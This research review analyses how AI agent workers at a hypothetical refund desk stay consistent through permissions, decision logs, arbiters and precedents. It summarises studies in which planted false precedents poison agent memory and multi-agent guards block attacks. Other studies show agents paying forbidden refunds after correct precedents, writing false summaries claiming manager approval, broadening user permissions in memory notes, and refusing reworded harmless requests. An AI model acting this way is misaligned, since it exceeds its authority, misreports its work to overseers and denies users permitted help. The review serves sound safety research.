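Zanzibar can answer most questions using permissions that are recent enough for the item concerned, even if they are not the latest. Pang and colleagues found that checks with tokens more than ten seconds old outnumbered those with newer tokens by about a hundred to one. A nearby copy of the permissions could answer most of the checks with older tokens. The whole system handled more than 10 million requests a second.

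The refund desk could use the same idea for customer files. Suppose worker 12 loses access to a file at 2:00, and at 2:01 another worker adds the customer's bank details. A check that used a copy of the permissions from 1:59 would let worker 12 see those details. If the store keeps a token with the bank details, any check on them has to use permissions from 2:01 or later.

Zanzibar's servers load changes to its configuration at slightly different times. A monitoring program tracks which versions are available to every server in a group, and each request uses one of those. A refund desk that copied this would stay on version 7 of its rules until all forty workers had version 8. The workers would all use the same version throughout the change, but the new rule would start later, and one stuck worker could delay it for everyone.

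All of this works because Zanzibar only handles questions with definite answers, such as whether Bob is on the list of readers, and not questions that require judgment, such as whether a late parcel was the shop's fault.

### A log of past decisions

A decision log is meant to help with those harder questions. An entry might contain the facts of a case, the ruling, the reason, the date and the version of the rules. Before deciding, a worker searches the log for similar cases. The search software typically turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the entries whose numbers are closest to the new case's.

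The shop has to choose who can write to the log. If every worker's ruling goes in automatically, the log fills quickly, but one bad ruling can mislead every worker that finds it. An attacker might also plant a false precedent, as several research groups have demonstrated with agents' memories. If a person approves each entry first, the log is safer, but workers may decide many similar cases before the first ruling appears.

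Even if entries appear instantly, the log can have the same kind of race as the budget. If workers 7 and 23 handle their late kettles in the same minute, both can search the log, find nothing and record opposite rulings. The database can reject a credit that would push a total over $1,000, but rulings have no total to check. To reject the second ruling, the software would have to detect that both cases raise the same question, which itself requires interpretation.

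Old entries are also a problem because a search for similar cases may return outdated ones. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this on five memory systems for AI agents. They gave each system an old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and passed the retrieved text to a model that had to choose an action. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one did not. The study covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each combination.

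None of the five systems handled withdrawn policies correctly in every case. Some never recorded that the old policy had lapsed. Others recorded the lapse but did not show it to the application, or showed it but still returned the old policy. Two systems returned both policies and, in every scenario, ranked the old one above its replacement. With those two systems, the agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The model received only the text of the two policies, with nothing to mark which was current.

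The study used policies that directly contradicted each other, while conflicts in a log of refund rulings would usually be subtler. But the log would depend on the same kind of search. The safest approach is probably to remove lapsed entries before the worker sees any results. Shen and colleagues built a filter that does this, and it worked when the memory system showed that an entry had lapsed or when the retrieved entries stated incompatible values. A ruling that a new rule has made obsolete without explicitly repealing it may meet neither condition, so somebody still has to mark it as lapsed.

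### Central rules with local checks

In several designs for teams of AI agents, rules are set in one place and applied in many. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) proposes a Coordinator that sets detection rules, thresholds and privacy settings and sends them to monitors called Sentinels. A Sentinel can sit beside one agent, check every message before delivery, or listen to all messages without being able to stop them. It applies the rules itself and reports incidents to the Coordinator, which can change the rules or isolate an agent. The Coordinator therefore keeps some central authority but does not have to judge every message. Gosmar and Dahl tested only the part of the design that detects harmful messages.

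*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Oracle, has been tested more broadly. It gives each agent a written charter that states its role, what it may send and receive, and what it may do. A separate configuration lists which agents may contact each other and what happens after a violation. For example, an agent that queries a database might be allowed to report to the coordinating agent but not to contact the email service directly. Ordinary code checks the routes and message formats, and a language model checks whether the content fits the charter. If the checks disagree, the strictest result applies, so the system doesn't need another model to decide.

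On six benchmarks, MAS-Guard reduced the success rate of attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the model that ran the agents. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate fell from 27.1% to 4.8%. Kachuee and colleagues then switched parts of the system on and off:

| Protection for GPT-5.6 Terra | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Code checks on routes, formats and capabilities only | 26.4% |
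| Model checks inside individual agents only | 7.8% |
| Model checks inside agents, plus model checks against charters | 5.1% |
| Everything | 4.8% |

The rules that could be checked exactly in code stopped few of these attacks. In one case, a request to make a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records. The request passed the code checks, but a model that compared it with the charter blocked it. Much of the protection therefore came from models' judgements. The benchmarks measured resistance to attacks, not whether two monitors with the same charter would make the same judgement.

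FlowReview ties each permission more narrowly, to an object, an operation, a destination, the acting agent and a policy version. At the refund desk, a permission might let worker 7 refund one kettle to the card that paid for it, under version 8. The worker could not use the permission for a different card, and it would lapse when version 9 arrived.

This precision is useful only if the system can tell which object an action involves. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues split protected records among several agents so that no single piece revealed a whole record. When a fixed program checked the pieces separately, 413 of 480 prohibited actions went through. When it checked them together, none did, and the agents completed 459 of 480 authorised actions either way. The researchers built the cases to expose this weakness, so the results don't show how often it occurs in ordinary work. Even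 when checking the pieces together, the program could not connect them in 19 of 168 cases where fifteen agents each held one piece, and the prohibited actions went ahead.

The Unified Policy Architecture is still mainly a proposal. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every agent's actions pass through a common rule engine that can allow them, deny them or ask a person. If rules conflict, denial takes priority, and if no rule applies, the engine denies the action. A small prototype gave the expected answer in all nine test cases, which is evidence that code can apply structured rules predictably. But the paper leaves to future work how several copies of the engine would keep their rules and decisions consistent, so the prototype is not evidence that the design would do this for forty separate workers.

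### Sharing the words but not the interpretation

Even a perfectly predictable rule engine needs a description of the case. In the Unified Policy Architecture, a language model can turn an ordinary request into fixed fields that the engine can process. Raghav and colleagues demonstrate this on one request, to read customer data in a sales database. For the late kettle, the model would have to fill in a field such as "whose fault". If worker 7 enters "shop" and worker 23 enters "courier", the engine will give them different answers.

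Even a rule as exact as "flag anything above 0.7" can have different effects when each model has to supply the score. In the Sentinel tests, Gosmar and Dahl gave two models the same instructions and thresholds and asked them to score 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages. Gemma 4 12B flagged 419 of the attacks, while Qwen3 8B flagged 217. Much of the difference arose because Qwen gave lower risk scores, and choosing a separate threshold for each model narrowed the gap considerably.

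Forty copies of one model avoid that particular problem. When Gosmar and Dahl ran Gemma twice on all 1,000 messages, every score was the same both times, but they used a single laptop, processed one message at a time and set the sampling temperature to zero. Refund workers would rarely have such steady conditions, so the conflicting answers that Yao and colleagues got from DeepSeek are probably a better guide to what would happen with the kettles.

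The owner can settle a dispute over what a rule means by writing the answer into the rules. If version 8 includes a sentence that counts a courier's delay as the shop's fault, workers 7 and 23 should both refund the kettle. But that sentence doesn't cover a customer who gave the wrong postcode and whose parcel the courier then held for an extra week. More sentences would help, but Liao and colleagues found that models became less consistent as the number of rules grew. The owner also has to find out that workers disagree. Neither worker can see the other's ruling from its own context, but a person could find both rulings in the decision log.

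## Does sending every question to one arbiter make the rulings agree?

Sending every question to one arbiter makes rulings agree more often, but the arbiter can still contradict itself on borderline cases. Workers 7 and 23 disagree about the late kettles partly because they frame the case differently and partly by chance. Submitting every case on a standard form reduces the effect of framing. Chance variation remains unless the arbiter stores and reuses its rulings, or its model is set to always give the same answer to the same text.

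### The arithmetic of conflicting rulings

Suppose worker 7 approves a refund with probability *p*, worker 23 approves the same refund with probability *q*, and neither ruling influences the other. They conflict if worker 7 approves and worker 23 denies, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), or if the reverse happens, which has probability *q*(1 − *p*). The chance of a conflict is therefore:

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

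Suppose worker 7 has read the courier's contract and approves 90% of the time, while worker 23 has just caught three customers lying and approves 30% of the time. The probability that they conflict is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%.

Now suppose both workers fill in the same form and send it to an arbiter, which approves a case described this way 60% of the time. Both probabilities are 0.6, so the formula reduces to the earlier 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two rulings conflict 48% of the time. The drop from 66% comes from the form, because two workers that read the form and decided for themselves would also conflict 48% of the time. A call to an arbiter without a memory is just another call to the same model. The reviewers in coding agents mostly rule through separate calls, so the same applies to them.

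How much the form helps depends on what it contains. Conflict drops to 18% if the form records enough for the arbiter to approve 90% of the time, but it is 50% if the form leaves the arbiter evenly split, which is the maximum for two independent calls that read the same text. A form that vague can raise conflict from 18% to 50% when two workers would each have approved 90% of the time on their own. The form should therefore ask for facts, such as who booked the courier and what the tracking record shows, and leave the question of fault to the arbiter.

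The arbiter could also make five separate calls for each ruling and return the majority answer. At *p* = 0.6, at least three of the five calls approve with probability 0.683, so two majorities conflict with probability 2 × 0.683 × 0.317, or about 43%. The same calculation for other cases gives these conflict rates:

| Chance that one call approves | One call per ruling | Majority of five | Majority of eleven |
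|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 3.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 18% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 32% | 11% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting works well when the model clearly favors one answer, but poorly on the close cases that cause the most conflict. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time, the arbiter would need about a hundred calls per ruling to bring conflict down to 4%.

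Most of the possible gain is in those borderline cases. If the model approved nine-tenths of the desk's requests with probability 98% and the other tenth with probability 60%, two rulings on the same request would conflict about 8% of the time on average. The borderline tenth would cause more than half of those conflicts.

If the software stores the arbiter's first ruling on a question and returns it whenever the question comes up again, the conflict rate is zero for any value of *p*. This works for identical forms, but matching similar cases takes judgment, as it does with the decision log. If the software instead shows the earlier ruling to a fresh call, the model may not follow it.

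Fixed output also gives zero conflict, but only when the text is identical. Without a standard form, it could increase conflict. If workers 7 and 23 each always gave their more likely answer, worker 7 would always approve and worker 23 would always deny, so they would conflict in 100% of cases instead of 66%.

### How much rulings vary between calls

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured this variation in four models, since superseded, that compared pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one or called a tie. Each model made every comparison ten times, with its version fixed and its temperature set to zero. The conflict rate in the formula above is how often two runs disagreed. On one benchmark, the rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7% on another.

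Gemini's 4.9% disagreement rate was concentrated in a minority of comparisons. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of comparisons, and on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The other models also disagreed on 34–40% of pairs of runs when a comparison got mixed verdicts. The models differed mainly in how many comparisons got mixed verdicts. Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from applying a policy, so the refund desk's rates could be quite different, but it would probably also have many stable cases and a minority close to a coin flip.

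In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) tested something closer to a policy ruling. Agents investigated 50 invented alerts about suspicious transactions and chose to escalate, dismiss or investigate further. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same choice in all three attempts on 82% of the alerts, and Gemini Flash on 68%. If three attempts don't all agree, at least two of the three possible pairs conflict, so on average two Sonnet runs conflicted on at least 12% of alerts and two Gemini runs on at least 21%. Some of these conflicts may have arisen because the agents looked things up in a different order. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B made the same choice all eight times on every alert. But the software recorded "investigate" whenever it could not read an answer, which may have made some models look more consistent than they were. Three attempts also miss more instability than eight do.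 Khatchadourian calculates that a model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will be unanimous in 73% of sets of three attempts, but in only 43% of sets of eight.

Borderline cases differ from model to model. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the 65 requests on which DeepSeek had split, and Luna decided 45 of them the same way all six times. A model that approved with probability 60% would do that on only about 5% of requests, so most of these were probably not borderline for Luna. Switching the arbiter to another model could therefore remove many conflicts, though it might add others on requests that DeepSeek decides consistently.

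### How much wording and the choice of model matter

For some decisions, rewording a request changes the ruling more often than repeating it does. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested at temperature zero whether chatbots answered or refused requests. They sent 370 harmful requests to two models five times each, and no request that received a safe response the first time received an unsafe one on a repeat. They also reworded 250 harmless requests in four ways. Depending on the model, 6–18% of these requests were answered in their original form but refused in at least one of the others. The rewordings included translation into Chinese, a much bigger change than two refund workers would usually make. Even so, the result suggests that a standard form could remove a good deal of disagreement that repeated calls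 on one wording would never reveal.

The wording of the arbiter's own instructions can also change its rulings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran a small test with two older OpenAI models and found that switching to an equivalent set of instructions changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. Those cases came from only ten questions, and Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, so the rate is probably lower for ordinary cases. An operator should still keep the arbiter's instructions fixed and retest after any edit.

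An arbiter that hears all its cases in one long conversation judges each case with a different history in its context. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) found that, across twelve models, a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts shifted the next verdict in the same direction by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as strong on items the model was already unsure about. Temkit's simplest remedy is to use a fresh context for each item, but the arbiter then loses the memory that might have kept it consistent.

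Different models also interpret the same rules differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) had three models judge 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for its models. Any two of them agreed on only 68–77% of the responses. One response gave a user a simplified example of how a bank assesses loan risk. Claude 4 Sonnet found it acceptable because it was educational, while o3 found a violation because it had no disclaimer about financial advice. Most disagreements came from different readings of the rules, and few from oversights. The researchers designed the requests to force a choice between competing values, so agreement should be higher on routine requests.

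Forty copies of one model avoid this source of disagreement whether or not they have an arbiter. Such disagreement becomes a problem when the operator replaces the arbiter's model, because the new model may apply the same rules more strictly or more leniently. Its rulings might then conflict with stored rulings from the old model. Among the judges compared in *SpecEval* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient and GPT-4.1 the strictest.

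Different models can agree almost completely when the question is precise enough. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), two models used the same rubric to check agents' saved notes against lists of reference claims, and they agreed on about 99% of 433,850 decisions. The rubric alone does not explain this agreement, because the models were newer than those in the other studies and the task was probably easier.

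### Agreement is not correctness

By the conflict formula, a model that approves the refund 98% of the time contradicts itself in about 4% of pairs, as does a model that approves it 2% of the time. If the owner would have approved the refund, the first model is right 98% of the time and the second only 2%. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* therefore treats its 99% agreement as evidence of consistency, not accuracy.

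Voting can make a wrong answer more likely. If the owner would deny a refund that a single model call approves 60% of the time, a majority of five calls approves it 68% of the time, and a majority of eleven approves it 75% of the time.

Storing the first ruling does not change the average number of mistakes either. Suppose forty customers have the same valid claim and the model approves it 60% of the time. If the model judges each claim separately, it will wrongly deny 16 of them on average. If its first ruling is stored and reused, there is a 60% chance that nobody is wrongly denied and a 40% chance that all forty are, so the average is still 16. The owner may prefer to store the ruling, because customers with the same claim get the same treatment and a single correction fixes every case.

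Disagreement can still be a useful warning. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, tested a small model with a program that asked each question in several wordings and counted how often the answers matched. The count separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. But when the program retried questions with low agreement, none of the final outcomes changed, and it made more than four times as many calls. In a later test, a larger model made too few mistakes for any benefit to show. At the refund desk, sending a case with split rulings to a person might be better than continuing to ask the model.

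A person can often settle such cases. Three annotators working for Yao and colleagues read the written policies and 40 of the requests on which DeepSeek had split. They judged each request independently, then agreed on a joint answer. They approved or denied 39 and decided that the remaining one lacked enough information. A split between a model's calls therefore does not show that the policy has no answer.

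### Clarifying the rule instead

A clearer rule changes *p* itself. If the extra sentence about courier delays raised the model's approval rate for the late kettle from 60% to 98%, conflict would fall from 48% to about 4%, and the workers wouldn't need an arbiter for that question.

He and colleagues tested how far rewording can go. They adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published for Claude and had five models apply each rule to 1,000 real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then automated the rewriting of five ambiguous rules:

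1. One model judged each conversation under twelve instructions borrowed from legal interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly or broadly. This simulated twelve reasonable readers.
2. Another model proposed new wordings.
3. The software kept wordings that reduced disagreement among the twelve readers. One version of the method also penalised large edits.

They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the readers agree, 0.41 when one reader out of twelve dissents, and 1 when they split evenly. On 5,000 conversations that the software had not used for the rewriting, the original rules scored between 0.27 and 0.41, and the best rewrites between 0.02 and 0.10. The new rules were about as long as the old ones, so this method may avoid some of the inconsistency that Liao and colleagues found when models had to consider many rules at once.

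Rewording can also change what a rule requires. One original rule said that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, while its replacement said only that it must not "promote or condone" them. A response about gardening arguably breaks the original rule by saying nothing against torture, but it clearly satisfies the replacement. That clarity is probably why the readers agreed more, but the replacement is also a weaker rule. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings did not think the meaning had shifted substantially, but He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule does what its author intended. The refund desk's owner could guard against this by trying each new wording on old cases and keeping it only if the rulings agree with each other and match the owner's own.

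The desk could also leave a rule unchanged and tell every worker how to interpret it. When He and colleagues gave all five models the same interpretive instruction, the models usually disagreed less than without one. Many different instructions reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did on others, so the owner would have to test each instruction too.

There seems to be no published experiment that gives the same cases to an arbiter, to workers with a shared log and to workers deciding independently, so it is unknown how much an arbiter would add once the rules are clear. The closest is probably *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), in which teams of agents had to divide up programming work among themselves. Agents wrote to the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's work and started on functions before the code they depended on was finished. A team could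 avoid all of these coordination failures and still disagree about what a rule means. A direct test for the refund desk would send each case through workers with different histories, then count how often the rulings conflict with each other and how often they differ from the owner's.

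## What do recorded past rulings do to new decisions?

Past rulings can give a worker information that the written rules leave out. They also make new decisions more likely to follow the log, even when the log is wrong. This effect is strongest when the past case is nearly identical to the new one.

### The case for precedents

Courts that follow case law decide a dispute partly by finding earlier disputes like it. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tried this on two tasks that depend on a group's unwritten standards. One was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, matching the average rating given either by people who had been targets of toxic posts or by people who had not.

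Some decisions relied on written guidelines and others on past cases. The method that used past cases had three steps:

1. Software found the 15 past cases most similar to the new one.
2. A person or a model marked the ones that were relevant.
3. The most common decision among the marked cases became the ruling.

In four of the five groups, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo was 21 to 33 percentage points more accurate with past cases than with guidelines. People were 16 to 23 points more accurate with past cases in those groups. Accuracy meant matching the moderators' actual decisions or the group's average rating. In the fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, users ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts. Past cases made no significant difference there, perhaps because its moderators tolerate ambiguous posts.

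The past cases probably helped because they reflected habits that nobody had written into the guidelines. A log of the refund desk's rulings could likewise reflect its owner's unwritten habits, as long as the owner made or agreed with those rulings. Chen and Zhang treated every past decision as correct.

Letting the past cases determine the ruling also seems to have been important. The people in the study also made a free decision after looking at the same cases. In the four groups where the vote had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from guidelines. Chen and Zhang did not test free decisions with the model because the cases would not all fit in its context at once. Their main result therefore supports a system in which the model picks the relevant precedents and a vote produces the ruling.

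The system in *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which moderates posts for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, leaves even less to the model. A model summarises each new post in fixed fields, and software then finds the 16 most similar past cases. Each case's label counts as a vote only if the post meets that case's own similarity threshold. If the post meets none of the thresholds, a person decides. When the policy changes, staff relabel the stored cases without changing the models. On a benchmark of posts about hostility between men and women, the system beat prompted and fine-tuned models both before and after a policy change.

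No model rules on the post after the search, so only the summary can introduce chance variation between rulings. But the method needs many cases (this test used 40,000), and it assumes that posts with similar descriptions deserve similar treatment. Two cases about late kettles can have nearly identical descriptions but deserve opposite rulings because in one of them the customer booked the courier.

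### Recorded rulings and facts have opposite effects

A refund desk would more likely show the precedents to a worker and let it decide. Yao and colleagues tested this arrangement. For each of the 65 requests that DeepSeek had sometimes approved and sometimes denied, one researcher wrote six near-copies with a few details changed. By that researcher's reading of the rules, three deserved approval and three deserved denial. The model then saw the policy, the request and three near-copies. Yao and colleagues could change the facts and the recorded rulings separately.

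One request came from the Steam customer who had played a game for 3 hours before an update removed its advertised co-op mode. The three past cases were near-copies of this request. In the first, the customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. In the second, the customer had been banned for cheating in that game, and in the third, the customer had waited 200 days and played for 120 hours. With no rulings recorded, DeepSeek denied the new request every time. With DENY recorded on all three cases, it denied the request six times out of six. With APPROVE wrongly recorded on them instead, it approved the request all six times, and in one reply it cited "similar past cases".

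The table gives DeepSeek's average approval rate over all 65 requests. Without any precedents, the rate was 55.1%.

| Ruling recorded on the three precedents | Facts of the precedents support approval | Facts of the precedents support denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded rulings from DENY to APPROVE raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points on average, and by 32.7 in GPT-5.6 Luna. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the models saw three past customers' claims with no rulings recorded, they approved the next claim less often if the past claims deserved approval than if they deserved denial. The difference was 26.2 points in DeepSeek and 21.0 in Luna.

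In a log with no mistakes, each case's ruling matches its facts, so the two effects partly cancel. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests after three correct approvals and 28.7% after three correct denials, a gap of about 15 points. Both rates are below the 55.1% it approved without precedents, so even a log with no mistakes would have made DeepSeek stricter on these requests.

Extra reasoning reduced the effect of the recorded rulings but did not remove it. In a separate test on invented policies, switching the rulings moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 55.1 points when it answered immediately and 37.5 points when it reasoned first.

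### Why good precedents might hurt a request

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the facts. In discriminative inference, the model uses the approvable cases to work out what the new request lacks. If three customers with good claims all played for less than 2 hours, the new customer's 3 hours stand out. In contrast bias, strong cases raise the standard the model applies, much as a teacher who has just read three excellent essays might give an average one a lower mark.

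Discriminative inference would not have reliably led to the right answer here, though it can be a sensible way to use precedents. Among the requests that human annotators had judged, the facts lowered approval by 24.6 points on those the annotators would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny. If the model had been responding only to real defects, approval should have dropped mainly on the requests the annotators would deny. Each group had only about 20 requests, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

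Researchers could separate the explanations by showing the model approvable cases that qualify under a rule unrelated to the new request. Those cases would not reveal anything the request lacks, so only contrast bias predicts a drop in approval. Yao and colleagues tried precedents written for a different request under the same policy, and the facts still lowered approval by 22.3 points. But most of those precedents relied on the same rules as the request's own near-copies, so both explanations remain possible.

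The answer would affect how an operator should design the log. If the model checks for what a request lacks, recording which facts decided each case might help. If strong cases raise the standard for approval, showing a mix of approvable and deniable cases might work better.

### When recorded rulings matter less

The recorded rulings had much less effect when the precedents came from a different request. Switching the rulings then changed approval by 9.0 points, and the true effect could plausibly have been zero. In the same run, switching them changed approval by 42.7 points when the precedents were near-copies of the request. The facts still had a large effect. A log that returns only loosely related cases could therefore make workers stricter or more lenient for no good reason while doing little to make their rulings agree.

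The effect was also weak outside borderline cases. Yao and colleagues tested 72 other requests, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. Switching the rulings moved approval by 4.0 points, which narrowly missed their threshold for statistical significance. But the precedents in this test came from different requests, and such precedents had little effect on borderline requests either.

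Luna's results suggest that rulings on near-copies can change decisions that otherwise look settled. Without precedents, Luna decided 45 of the 65 requests the same way all six times. Switching the rulings on near-copies still changed approval by 27.2 points on those 45 requests, compared with 45.0 points on the other 20. A desk that tested its workers without the log could conclude that a question was settled and then get different answers once the workers used the log.

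### How an accidental ruling could steer later ones

Averaged over both kinds of facts, DeepSeek approved about 59% of requests after APPROVE rulings and 17% after DENY rulings. Suppose refund requests for the late kettles are approved at these average rates, the first ruling on them depends on chance in sampling, and every later search returns that ruling. Then about 24 of the next forty customers would get refunds if the first ruling was an approval, and about 7 if it was a denial, even though the customers' claims and the rules would be the same in both cases.

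If each search instead returns only the most recent ruling, the first ruling matters less with each customer. It changes the second customer's chance of approval by 42 points, the third's by 18 and the fourth's by 7. Approval eventually settles at about 29% whatever the first ruling was, compared with 55% without a log, so the desk could become much stricter without anyone changing the policy. This happens because a recorded denial lowers the chance of approval by 38 points, while a recorded approval raises it by only 4.

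These calculations are illustrations, because Yao and colleagues did not test a chain in which each new ruling becomes a precedent for the next. In their experiment, all three precedents carried the same ruling, and a single precedent or a mixed set might have less effect. The averages cover 65 requests and may not describe any individual request well. Workers steered towards approval can also still disagree often. By the conflict formula, two requests that each have a 59% chance of approval get opposite rulings 48% of the time.

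The closest test of a chain comes from agents that save their own work and use it as examples later. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents, mostly running on the older model GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, another predicted a car's path and the third identified attacks on a network. Each began with a small set of examples, and the researchers varied what it could add:

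| What the agent could add | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything it produced | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Only work that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only work that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are success rates. Agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, and the difference was clear for two of them. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues ran the driving agent again with correct answers in place of its own saved work. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent saved everything or saved what a model approved, which suggests that it was copying its earlier mistakes.

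Unlike these tasks, a borderline refund may have no obvious right answer, but the results still favour having a person approve entries before they reach the log. Model approval is a less reliable substitute, since it greatly helped the hospital agent but made the driving agent perform worse than when it saved nothing.

### Checking stored rulings

Yao and colleagues tested a way to limit the damage from wrong rulings already in a log. Before the worker sees a past case, a verifier model decides it again from its facts, without seeing the stored ruling. The new decision replaces the old one. For the test, they built a store of 468 past cases under invented policies and deliberately reversed some of the rulings.

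When a quarter of the rulings were reversed at random, the wrong rulings shifted DeepSeek's decisions by 15.7 points. The researchers' preset target was to cut this shift by at least 70%. Four versions of the verifier cut it by an estimated 31% to 50%, but these estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

That measure also counted the verifiers' own mistakes. In a further analysis, which they had not planned in advance, the researchers measured how far decisions moved in the direction of the reversed rulings, compared with decisions made from a correct log:

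| What DeepSeek saw | A random quarter of rulings reversed | The quarter that searches ranked highest reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored rulings | 18.3 points | 40.2 points |
| Stored rulings, with an instruction to work out each past decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Stored rulings, taking the majority of four calls | 17.6 | 43.1 |
| Past cases without rulings | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Rulings from a verifier, four versions | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
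| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

By this measure, the verifiers removed most of the distortion. A majority vote did not help, because all four calls read the same wrong rulings. Omitting the rulings worked about as well as a verifier when the errors were random, but less well when they were in the cases that searches ranked highest. The last row is above zero because a correct log also influences decisions, and a worker without a log loses that influence. DeepSeek's result calls for some caution, because it had already confirmed the correct answers to most of the cases in the store, which made verifying easier. Claude Haiku 5.5 did about as well in the same role, though.

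A verifier can correct slips, such as an approved refund that the policy plainly excludes. It could do harm when a past ruling settled a question that the policy left open. If the owner had ruled that the shop was responsible for courier delays, a verifier given only the words "where the fault was ours" might reverse that ruling. The log would need to mark the owner's rulings so that the verifier did not change them.

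### One correct release, then a wrong one

A correct ruling can lead a model to make a wrong one later. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 publicly downloadable models small enough to run on one graphics processor. Each model handled a queue of ten items in a single conversation. In one version, the items were refund requests, and any refund above a limit needed a manager's approval. The third request was either an ordinary refund or a large one that a manager had approved, which the model could correctly pay. The seventh was for a large refund that no manager had approved. Other versions involved deleting files, some under a legal hold, and removing software packages, some still in use.

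In all 13 models, violations were more common after the correct release. The share of runs without a violation fell most for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, from 94.5% to 47.1%. For Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 99.5% to 76.6%. Seed-OSS-36B changed least, from no violations to 4 in 1,536 runs, which could be chance. Tian and colleagues report each model at the settings that produced its largest effect, so the drop may be smaller at other settings.

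The models seem to have copied their own earlier action. When the researchers edited the history so that a model had skipped the permitted item, it became more likely to skip the forbidden one too. The same edit to an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect. The similarity of the earlier refund also mattered. Qwen3.5-4B never paid a forbidden $2,400 refund when the queue contained no earlier large refund. It paid the forbidden refund in 13.5% of runs after correctly paying $210, and in 56% after correctly paying $2,150.

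Tian and colleagues found that writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model they tested this way. At the refund desk, the status could be a line such as "manager's approval: none". Such a line practically gives the model the answer, and a payment program with the same information could block the refund itself. The method also works only for facts that somebody has already established, so a database could not supply a line saying whose fault the late kettle was.

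Tian and colleagues also had the same model judge each release again in a fresh context. This worked for six of the seven models they tried, but it made the models interrupt the user more often. Training worked better. When they trained eleven of the models to imitate a less affected model's decisions, the safe rate after a correct release rose to nearly 100% in all eleven.

### From one session to a shared log

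In these tests, the precedent was the model's own action earlier in the same conversation. The result therefore applies most directly to an arbiter that keeps its past rulings in context or a worker that handles many refunds in one session. The task prompts did not state the rules about holds and approvals, and the models mostly answered without extended reasoning, so the effect might be smaller at a desk with clear written rules.

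A shared log mostly contains other workers' rulings, which may influence a model less than its own. When Tian and colleagues rewrote the history so that somebody else had handled the earlier item, most of the effect disappeared in six of seven models. But this did not work on a new task, approving timesheets, and part of the improvement came from the rewritten record itself. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, recorded rulings had a large effect even though they came from a database and nothing suggested that the model had made them.

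The reviewers in coding agents keep no log of rulings, so their records cannot show how strong either effect would be in practice.

The risk of false entries carries over most clearly. At the end of some runs, the models wrote summaries that listed the forbidden item as approved when only the earlier item was. One summary listed both the $2,150 and $2,400 refunds as approved by a manager. If workers wrote their own log entries, a later worker could find a false fact next to the wrong ruling. A verifier that decided the case again from those facts would probably confirm the mistake. The payment program should therefore copy facts such as approvals from the original records.

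Workers' summaries can also turn a single decision into a general rule. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told an agent during minor coding chores that it didn't need to keep asking for confirmation, and the agent then wrote a note for future sessions. Of 599 such notes, 93% gave broader permission than the user had. In later simulated tasks with high stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an unsafe action in 66% to 81% of runs with a note, but almost never without one. Raw transcripts of the same chores usually did less harm than the notes. These were one agent's private notes, but a refund worker could make the same mistake by recording "courier delays are our fault" after a case involving one misdirected van.

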